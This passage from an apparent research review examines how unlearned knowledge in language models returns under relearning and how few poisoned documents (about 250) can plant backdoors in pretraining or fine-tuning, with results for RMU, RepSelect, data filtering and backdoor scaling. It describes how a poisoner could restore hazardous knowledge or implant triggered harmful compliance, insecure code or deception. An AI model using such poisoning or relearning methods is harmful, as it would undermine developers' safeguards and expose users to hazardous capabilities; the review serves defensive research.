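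This is a fair criticism of BLUR, but the new measurement has weaknesses too. It compares the relearned model's answers with those of the original model using ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Unlearned models often produce gibberish, so the score could rise somewhat when the model goes back to writing normal sentences, even if it doesn't recall the facts. Taking the best result during training also favors the attacker, because a poisoner can't decide when the developer stops training.

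They think sentence form matters more than topic, and they tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7b. The model unlearned ten authors, and the target was the answer to questions that give an author's birthplace and date of birth and ask for the full name. They compared two relearning sets:

- The same-topic set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born.
- The same-form set asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the target questions.

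The same-form set restored more than the same-topic set under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, the same-form set brought names back within a few training steps, while the same-topic set never did, even though its questions contained the missing names. The model trained on the sentence "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait" and still couldn't name him from his birthplace and date of birth.

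They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. If d is that number, the similarity is 1 − d / (length of the longer text). The average similarity to the target was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set. The same-form set's gradients were also much closer to the target's. When they rewrote the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning, the model was considerably harder to restore. This is good evidence that, on TOFU, unlearning had largely suppressed a way of answering.

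It's less clear that this carries over to hazardous knowledge. TOFU asks for every author's name in nearly the same sentence, so a model can lower its unlearning loss by suppressing that one pattern. Research papers on pathogens don't have a pattern like this. On WMDP, Hu and colleagues varied the relearning text after gradient ascent and got these multiple-choice scores:

| Relearning text | Accuracy on WMDP |
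|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant background in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant background in English | 47.8% |

The German text worked nearly as well as the English, even though it shares only its subject with the questions and very little of their wording or sentence form. Its effect must have come mostly from its topic. The failure of gibberish also limits what can be concluded from the Lorem Ipsum result, which concerns a different subject and a different score.

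Hu and colleagues offer another explanation, which is how strongly the sample is associated with the missing answer. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists. They then retrained it only on the parts of the lists up to "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model completed the pair in 100% of tests when the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. The type of text also mattered. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test and a list of women's names in 20%, while gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each restored it in 9%.

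Topic, sentence form and association could all make two gradients similar, so the results may not conflict. Which one matters most probably depends on what the unlearning suppressed. On TOFU, unlearning largely suppressed a way of answering, and samples in the same form reversed this. RMU suppressed the processing of a broad subject, which would explain why any biology samples helped bring the knowledge back. Settling the question for hazardous knowledge would require varying topic and form separately on a benchmark such as WMDP.

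The same idea may explain why ten passages of general biology restored the RMU model while a hundred honest answers left Tang and Khanna's models almost unchanged. Their models had already learned to answer honestly under pressure, and the later training used honest answers that the models themselves had written, so it contained little to learn and nothing that conflicted with the unlearning. The learning rate is an unlikely explanation, because the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of total training, was higher for the hundred honest answers (0.01) than for the ten biology passages (0.006).

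### What a sample count leaves out

"Ten samples" can mean different amounts of training. Łucki and colleagues went through their samples three times and updated the weights after each sample, so ten samples gave 30 updates. Tang and Khanna used each sample once, so ten samples gave 10 updates, at half the learning rate. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Relearning data | Amount of training | Learning rate | Measure of success |
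|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues, WMDP | 5 or 10 samples | 15 or 30 updates | 0.0002 | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues, TOFU | Facts about ten authors, with one book each | Up to 60 updates of 8 samples | 0.0002 | Correct title in a written answer |
| Hu and colleagues, WMDP | Background text for 15 questions | One or two passes | 0.00001 | Grade from 1 to 10 for a written answer |
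| Tang and Khanna, deception | 10 examples | 10 updates | 0.0001 | False claim in a written answer |

Even the learning rates aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights in the main WMDP experiment. The other experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, usually at a higher learning rate. Tang and Khanna report that merging the unlearning adapter into the model and attacking the merged model with a new adapter changed their rates but not their conclusions.

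By the formula above, each update adds a small amount to the probability of the hidden answer, and that amount grows with the learning rate. Halving the learning rate might therefore require about twice as many updates for the same effect, which could come from more samples or more passes over the same ones. This holds only for small changes, and the TOFU results show that extra training can eventually make recovery worse. Still, a claim that "ten samples are enough" is incomplete without the training settings, which the developer chooses and a poisoner would have to accept.

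The choice of test can matter even more. Hu and colleagues trained an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on their background text and tested it in two ways:

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Average grade for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.9 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| After relearning | 48.1% | 2.2 |

The model had nearly recovered on the multiple-choice questions, but its written answers were still almost useless, and most of them repeated a single token. Hu and colleagues raised the grade to 4.8 by setting the weights of the damaged layer to zero before the relearning, though multiple-choice accuracy was then only 40.3%. Someone who can only add text to the training data could not do this, because it requires direct access to the weights.

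Łucki and colleagues noticed a similar gap when they attacked the RMU model with specially constructed prompts. The prompts that restored the most accuracy didn't always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Their fine-tuning results for RMU are also multiple-choice scores, so the same caution applies to the recovery to 62.4% after five samples. Relearning is a greater concern for gradient ascent and NPO, where it restored most of the quality of the written answers as well.

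## How much longer stronger unlearning and data filtering hold

The experiments so far mostly tested RMU, gradient ascent and NPO, which are all methods from 2024 or earlier. Several newer ones are designed to survive relearning. None can survive unlimited training, because enough text on a subject will teach it to any model, so it makes more sense to describe durability as a curve than as a yes or a no. Let n be the amount of later training, in samples, tokens or steps, and s(n) the model's score after it. The share of the lost knowledge that has returned is

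R(n) = (s(n) − s(0)) / (s_original − s(0))

Recovery is 0 just after unlearning and 1 when the model is back at its original score. In Łucki and colleagues' biology test, recovery for RMU had reached 0.94 at five samples.

Papers usually report a single point on the curve of recovered score against further training. Some fix the amount of training and report how far the score returns, while others fix the score and report how much training it takes to reach it. If a model recovers 90% of its knowledge in ten steps and the last 10% in ten thousand, its unlearning looks fragile when measured by the score after ten steps, but durable when measured by the steps needed for full recovery. Someone who can place only a few poisoned samples is limited to the beginning of the curve.

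### Unlearning in stages

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to make image classifiers more durable by moving their weights further from the original. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, instead try to prevent a single change from hiding the whole forget set. Their method splits the set into groups, say A, B and C, and unlearns them in stages:

1. Unlearn A, while training the model to keep B, C and the retain set.
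2. Unlearn A and B, while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn all three, while keeping the retain set.

In the first stage, the model has to suppress A without suppressing B. Training the model on B later should undo the suppression from the second and third stages but not the first, so A should stay hidden.

This worked in only one direction in a toy classifier that sorts points on a plane. Retraining on B brought accuracy on A back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after unlearning in stages. Even then, retraining on A still restored B almost completely.

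Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, using random thirds of WMDP as the groups. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one group, either as multiple-choice questions or as running text, and tested it on another. The table shows the best accuracy reached during fine-tuning, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | RMU, text | Staged RMU, questions | Staged RMU, text |
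|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 48% | 31% | 44% |
| A | B | 41% | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |

The first group is well protected against questions from the last, but the last group is slightly worse off than under plain RMU. Running text also weakens the protection considerably, and it is what a poisoner could most easily place on a website. The groups are random parts of one subject, so a poisoner who wrote about that subject in general might well cover some of A without knowing how the developer divided it. Qian and colleagues did not test relearning on unrelated data, but they conjecture that their method would help there too.

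A staged version of SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, gave weaker protection that worked in both directions. Each stage needs careful tuning, and the model has to distinguish every pair of groups. The number of pairs grows from three with three groups to 45 with ten, so the method is unlikely to work with many groups.

### Changing what relearning does not repair

Two papers from 2026 offer a more detailed explanation of why relearning is so quick. A layer's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ranked these directions for Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. They found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation and carry what many texts have in common, while many minor directions carry details specific to a few texts.

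Gradient ascent mostly changed the activations along the dominant directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less along the minor ones. A simplified model of training predicts this. If σ² is the variance along a direction, the share of the change that T steps of relearning will reverse is roughly

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, and it assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

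That assumption may help explain why ten passages of general biology restored so much. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, translated the directions into words and found that the dominant ones in hazardous biology text correspond to terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and to common words such as "the". Minor directions respond to narrow details, such as a method for engineering one strain of rotavirus. Harmless biology text contains plenty of the general terms, so it could repair changes along the dominant directions without supplying any of the narrow details.

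Xiao and colleagues therefore propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average activation and the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss. RMU's forget loss becomes

L_forget = average over tokens of forget text of ‖P(h(t)) − c·u‖²

where P is the subtraction and c is again RMU's coefficient. MCU can be added to other methods too. One is MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward blocks of the network, where models seem to store most facts, to give outputs unrelated to their original ones. Another is Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

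Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the model unlearns all the facts, is then retrained on four-fifths of them, and answers questions about the rest. The table shows the results for WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.0%. The last column is R, calculated from the other figures.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
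| RMU + MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 58% |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9% | 47.6% | 55% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2% | 39.5% | 23% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 85% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 81% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 18% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

MCU achieves little by itself. Most of the improvement for MLP Breaking comes from CIR. Adding MCU lowers accuracy further, from 29.7% to 26.4%, but that would be only about five questions if the test group were as large as Deeb and Roger's 157. MCU made a clearer difference on the cybersecurity questions, where adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead left accuracy at about 37%, which supports the explanation based on dominant directions.

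With the combined method, biology accuracy stayed close to guessing even after an attack that used most of the benchmark, far more than a few samples. The method also did little damage to the model, lowering its MMLU score only from 65.1% to 64.5%, whereas plain RMU lowered it to 45.5%. But the result depends on how many directions MCU removes. When it removed two instead of eight, relearning brought biology accuracy back to 36.7%, a worse result than without MCU.

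### RepSelect and the difference between knowledge and behaviour

Sondej and colleagues start from a similar diagnosis. They measured how much of each weight update fell in the 50 strongest directions of the forget set's activations. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B and between 33% and 41% for the older unlearning methods, so unlearning and relearning largely changed the same thing.

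RepSelect avoids these directions as follows:

1. Train a temporary adapter on the forget set to bring out the knowledge or behaviour.
2. Go through the forget set once and add up the weight changes that would make its text less likely.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in this sum and shrink each in proportion to its strength. If one is ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512, a tenth of it remains.
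4. Apply the result as a single update and discard the adapter.

Only about 6% of RepSelect's update fell in the top 50 directions. A run takes between 5 and 20 minutes.

To measure durability, Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model for ten passes over related data (282 short texts for biology) and kept the result from the point where the attack was most successful. They measured the average probability the model gave to each token of the correct or harmful answer, on questions that were in neither the forget set nor the relearning data.

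| Model and target | Original | After RepSelect | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hazardous biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, advice on animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, advice on animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

After RepSelect unlearned biology knowledge, relearning recovered only about 11% of what Llama had lost and 25% of what Qwen had lost. An attacker who knew about RepSelect and targeted the directions it uses did worse than one who only fine-tuned the model.

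The animal-abuse results are much less reassuring, because both models ended up more likely to give the harmful answer than before unlearning. The same fine-tuning also raises this probability in a model that has had no unlearning, and the relearned probability was about 13% lower per token than in that model. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer would have only about 0.1% of the probability it has without unlearning. But that figure is for one exact wording, and the chance that a model gives harmful advice in some other wording could fall far less. As with Tang and Khanna's deceptive models, a behaviour seems easier to bring back than a body of facts.

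The finding that RepSelect reduces answer probability after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method also needs careful interpretation. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, RMU lowered Llama's probability on the biology answers only from 0.160 to 0.159, and NPO lowered it to 0.136, so there was hardly any unlearning for the attack to undo. The comparison shows that RepSelect can suppress far more knowledge without side effects, but the small recovery in the table is better evidence that its unlearning lasts.

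### Forgetting only as much as necessary

A method can improve on every standard benchmark and still be easy to reverse. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, designed theirs to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes. It makes the model uncertain about each token of the forget set, up to a limit:

loss for one token = max(0, τ · log V − H)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, H is the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) and log V is the highest value H can take. With τ at 0.7, the loss for a token becomes zero when the prediction reaches 70% of the maximum uncertainty, and training then stops pushing that uncertainty higher. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three steps on the retain set to repair any damage.

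When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors in TOFU, BLADE reduced the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.009 and kept the model useful. The average was 0.116 for the reference model, which was retrained without those authors. BLADE also beat the retrained model on the paper's combined score, 0.803 to 0.677, but it can't have removed more knowledge than retraining did. The score rewards low probabilities even when they are lower than a model without the knowledge would give.

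Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that BLADE's performance degrades when someone fine-tunes the model on the original forget data. They suspect that the method changes the weights just enough to pass, without a safety margin. BLADE also cannot completely remove what the model learned, because it trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights frozen. Anyone who can disable the adapter gets the original model back. The researchers consider this a practical advantage because it makes mistakes easy to reverse.

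### Models that never learned the subject

One way to keep hidden knowledge out of a model is to train a new one to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Lee and colleagues (2025) try this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. According to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the new model can match the performance of one trained only on harmless data. Sondej and colleagues agree that the method is effective, but note that it takes about as much compute as pretraining. With that much compute, a developer could instead pretrain a model without the hazardous material.

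Data filtering usually works on whole documents. A small classifier model labels each document, and the developer discards those it marks as hazardous. The classifier misses some hazardous documents and flags some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A higher threshold for flagging documents would discard less harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

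Shilov and colleagues test a method, selective gradient masking, that tolerates hazardous documents the classifier has missed. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in their main experiment one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 4,096 units in the feed-forward blocks. Training then depends on the label:

- Text that is clearly on the unwanted subject updates only the reserved part.
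- Text that is clearly on other subjects passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to do without it.
- Text without a clear label updates the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Missed documents do less harm than under filtering because the model stores most of what it learns from them in the reserved weights, which already specialise in their subject. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, the method was meant to remove Spanish, but 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. The finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

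Shilov and colleagues tested relearning on models with 254 million weights, which they trained on English Wikipedia while trying to keep biology out. A weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They applied RMU to a model for comparison. They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology articles was as low as that of a model trained on all the articles.

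| Method | Steps to reach the ordinary model's loss | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up about 137 million (3.7%) of the 3.7 billion training tokens. The strictly filtered model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had seen in all its training, as we would expect if it was learning the subject for the first time. The RMU model needed only about a tenth as much, so most of its knowledge had presumably survived.

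Gradient masking slows general training by around 5%, and a slightly worse model might take longer to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general performance. Later in fine-tuning, the masked model's curve merged with the weakly filtered model's, so some of masking's small advantage over weak filtering may come from producing a slightly worse model, but its large difference from RMU remains.

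### Filtering words instead of documents

Otherwise harmless documents can also contain short passages of hazardous knowledge. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from fragments of it in English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compare loss masking, which lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them, with removal, which also replaces those tokens with a blank marker.

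The models had from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web text. At the largest size, an ordinary model needed about a seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with removal, and about a thirtieth to match the one trained with document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

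They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, compared with RMU, undoing the filtering took

- 1.5 times as many tokens for document filtering
- 3 times as many for loss masking
- 13 times as many for removal.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining under every method, but this amount fell most steeply for RMU. Filtering's advantage therefore grew with model size, at least over the range tested. Today's leading models are far larger, so extending the trend to them is speculative.

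The 1.5 figure for document filtering is surprisingly low next to the factor of more than six in the Wikipedia experiment. Rathi and Radford also cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made a model with 6.9 billion weights about ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as the best safeguards applied after training. These figures may differ because some filters let more through than others. The fine-tuning text could also explain part of the difference, because both the filtered and the unlearned models in Rathi and Radford's test could lower their loss by picking up the style of medical papers, which the unfiltered model had seen little of. That would bring both to the target sooner, whatever they knew about medicine. Filtering lasted longer than RMU in these experiments, but the size of its advantage varied.

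### Five samples or thirteen million tokens

Undoing RMU took 13 million tokens on the Wikipedia test, while five samples restored most of the model's biology score in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. Much of the difference comes from what each test measures. A multiple-choice answer is correct if the right option is the most likely of the four. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30%, and each of the others less, gets full credit with a loss on that answer of −ln 0.30, or about 1.2. A model that gives it 90% gets the same credit with a loss of about 0.1. The Wikipedia test requires the average loss over thousands of articles to return to its old level, and that average covers every token, including names, figures and turns of phrase that no exam would ask about.

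The two experiments also measure different amounts of recovery. The five samples left the RMU model slightly short of its original score, while the token counts are for full recovery. Rathi and Radford observed that the RMU model's loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, then levelled off, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. The last part of the recovery probably took most of the RMU model's 13 million tokens.

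The gap is much smaller when measured in training steps instead of tokens. Łucki and colleagues updated the weights 15 times with their five samples, and Shilov and colleagues updated them 50 times. But each of those 50 steps used 260,000 biology tokens, and no one has tested whether fewer tokens per step would have worked as well. Zephyr-7B, which Łucki and colleagues used, also has almost thirty times as many weights as Shilov and colleagues' model.

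The token counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for estimating how much text a poisoner would need. They may even understate the advantage of filtering against a poisoner. If an RMU model regains its knowledge quickly at first and a filtered model has to learn everything gradually, the two differ most after a few samples and least near full recovery, where both experiments measured them. A direct test would fine-tune a filtered model on five or ten passages and then ask it multiple-choice questions. Neither experiment did this, and the Wikipedia models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results.

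### What a filtered model can still learn

Filtering leaves no hidden knowledge for relearning to recover, but the model can still learn the material from scratch. A hundred passages of 1,000 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what the strictly filtered Wikipedia model needed to catch up on biology, so a poisoner could not use them to teach it the subject. The poisoner might still teach it something narrow, such as one dangerous procedure, if the passages spelled it out and the model saw them often enough. Those passages would have to contain the hazardous material itself, so a filter on the later training data might catch them. Harmless text on a neighbouring subject, which worked so well against RMU, would fail here because it can only restore knowledge the model already has.

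Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to share this weakness, which they note O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models.

Ordinary unfiltered data may be a greater risk to a developer than poisoned samples. Suppose the strictly filtered Wikipedia model were later trained on unfiltered text with the same 3.7% share of biology. About 2.5 billion tokens of that text would contain 92 million biology tokens, and if the model learned from them as quickly as it did in the fine-tuning test, it would catch up without any poisoning. Hazardous material is much rarer than biology is on Wikipedia, so this would take longer in practice. But the protection lasts only if the developer keeps filtering in every later round of training.

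## How the number of poisoned samples needed changes with scale

In most of the relearning experiments, the chosen samples made up all of the training data, whereas a poisoner's samples would be a tiny part of a much larger dataset. How much the rest of the data protects a developer depends on whether an attack needs a certain fraction of the data to be poisoned or a certain number of poisoned samples. Researchers have studied this question mostly with backdoors, which teach a model something new instead of bringing back something hidden, so the results apply to unlearning only by analogy.

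### From a fraction to a count

Write N for the number of documents in the training set and k for the number of poisoned documents that an attack needs. The two hypotheses are

fixed fraction: k = f · N

fixed count: k = c

where f and c are constants. Larger models usually train on more data, so the hypotheses disagree about which models are most at risk. With a fixed fraction, poisoning becomes impractical as models grow. With a fixed count, it becomes easier, because a larger training set has more places where someone could insert the same few documents.

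Early studies didn't settle how the number of poisoned samples needed changes with scale. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes attacks that used as few as 100 samples, but only during fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining data could affect the finished chatbot. They assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data and tried four attacks on models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The simplest attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, still worked when the attacker controlled 0.001% of the data.

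All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens and 0.001% was always 1 million. The experiment therefore could not show whether the fraction or the number of poisoned tokens mattered. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported their results as fractions, which suggests that an attack on a model trained on a trillion tokens would need ten times as much poison.

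The table shows how much the two hypotheses differ for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well. It assumes each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents in 0.1% of the data | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
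| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of these four sizes from scratch. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

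They used the gibberish backdoor, partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other behaviours show up only once a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | preceding tokens))

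A perplexity of 50 means the average token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. In these experiments, the text was noticeably worse once the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The same 250 documents were enough for both the largest model and the smallest one trained on its usual dataset, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

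Because these runs tried only three counts, they narrow the requirement only to between 100 and 250 documents. It could have grown up to 2.5-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest without changing the outcome. But the results rule out the fixed-fraction hypothesis, which predicts a more than 40-fold increase as the dataset grows from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion. The timing of the backdoors is also evidence against it. At any stage of training, say halfway, every model had seen the same share of its poisoned documents but a very different amount of clean text. The backdoors still appeared at similar stages, most consistently in the runs with 500 documents.

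The runs with half and double the data vary the amount of clean data without changing the model, whereas the other runs change both together. In those other runs, a larger model might learn faster from each poisoned document but have its poison more diluted, so the two effects might cancel out. Varying the clean data fourfold for the same model made little difference to the attack.

### Density, order and clean training

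Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. To save computation, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its data and intermediate versions. They kept the total amount of training the same and varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had about the same success rate, regardless of the poison fraction.

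The number of poisoned samples needed also depended on how densely they were packed into batches. Training updates the model's weights once per batch, and Pythia's batches contain 1,024 texts. A set of 1,000 poisoned samples takes part in about ten updates if a tenth of each batch is poisoned, but only two if half is. The denser batches needed more poisoned samples for the same success, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, nearly every one should land in a different batch, so the number of poisoned updates is almost the same as the number of documents.

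In another test, they took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training and trained each one on batches made entirely of poisoned samples. At the same learning rate, four batches were enough for the attack to reach a high success rate on all three versions, so more clean training beforehand didn't make the model harder to poison. However, four such batches contain more than 4,000 samples, so the test doesn't show how the versions would respond to a small number of them.

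Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoor, but slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps weakened it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The speed also depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In three models, the backdoor started with almost perfect success but weakened at different rates. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but later had the higher success rate of the two. Souly and colleagues decline to generalize from three cases.

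### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Poisoned samples are most diluted in pretraining, but much of a developer's later training is fine-tuning on far smaller datasets. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the number of poisoned samples needed.

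GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, gave similar results. For the language-switching backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

To describe the dependence on dataset size, they had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For Llama it found

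success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned samples. Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. A fixed fraction would have required 3,000 in the larger dataset. For Pythia the program found a formula that doesn't contain n at all. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations produce different formulas, so these are convenient summaries of what they measured and a poor basis for extrapolation.

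Training settings changed the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. On GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, multiplying the learning rate by 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The drop would have been larger, to about six, if learning rate and number of updates were interchangeable.

The position of the poisoned samples also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when they were spread evenly through the data. When they all came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. When they all came last, 100 or more worked well at a constant learning rate, but they were much less effective when the learning rate fell towards zero during the run, as it often does in practice. Twenty samples could create a backdoor at the beginning of training but not at the end, as if the clean fine-tuning had made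 the model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this difference.

### Why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little

A simple model shows when to expect a fixed count and when to expect a fixed fraction. Suppose that each poisoned update strengthens the backdoor by δ, and that each step of clean training removes a small share λ of whatever strength it has. If k poisoned updates are spread evenly over a run of T steps, the strength at the end is about

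δ · k · (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the strength is about δ · k, so for a given δ it depends only on the number of poisoned samples. When λT is large, the strength is close to δ · k / (λT), so it depends on k/T, the poisoned share of the training steps, and a run twice as long needs twice as many poisoned samples to reach the same strength. For example, a run with λT of 0.1 keeps about 95% of the strength that the poison supplied, while a run with λT of 10 keeps only about 10%.

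For a backdoor, λ should be small, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and training on it should hardly change how the language model responds to the trigger. The slow decline in Pythia fits this, although that decline is logarithmic and the decay model assumes an exponential one. Even a small λ could matter in a long enough training run. Hidden knowledge may behave differently, because ordinary text on related subjects could strengthen or weaken it.

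Poison that damages a model's general quality is an instructive contrast. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a share ε of the pretraining data with corrupted text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and both changed with the size of the model and the length of training. This kind of harm depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If a were 0.5, for instance, spreading the same poison through a hundred times as much data would reduce the damage tenfold. Clean text counteracts this harm because it directly trains the model to predict clean text, but it has little effect on the behaviour planted by a backdoor attack.

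### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Souly and colleagues' other explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset any dilution. Part of their evidence comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), who varied model size and kept the dataset the same in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. The number and fraction of poisoned samples were therefore the same for every model.

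Bowen and colleagues used three kinds of poison. One trained the model to answer harmful questions, another gave it a political bias, and the third made it write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. In most model families, larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster. The evidence for this was weaker for the insecure code, the only poison with a trigger, and they call it suggestive but inconclusive. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were apparently more resistant.

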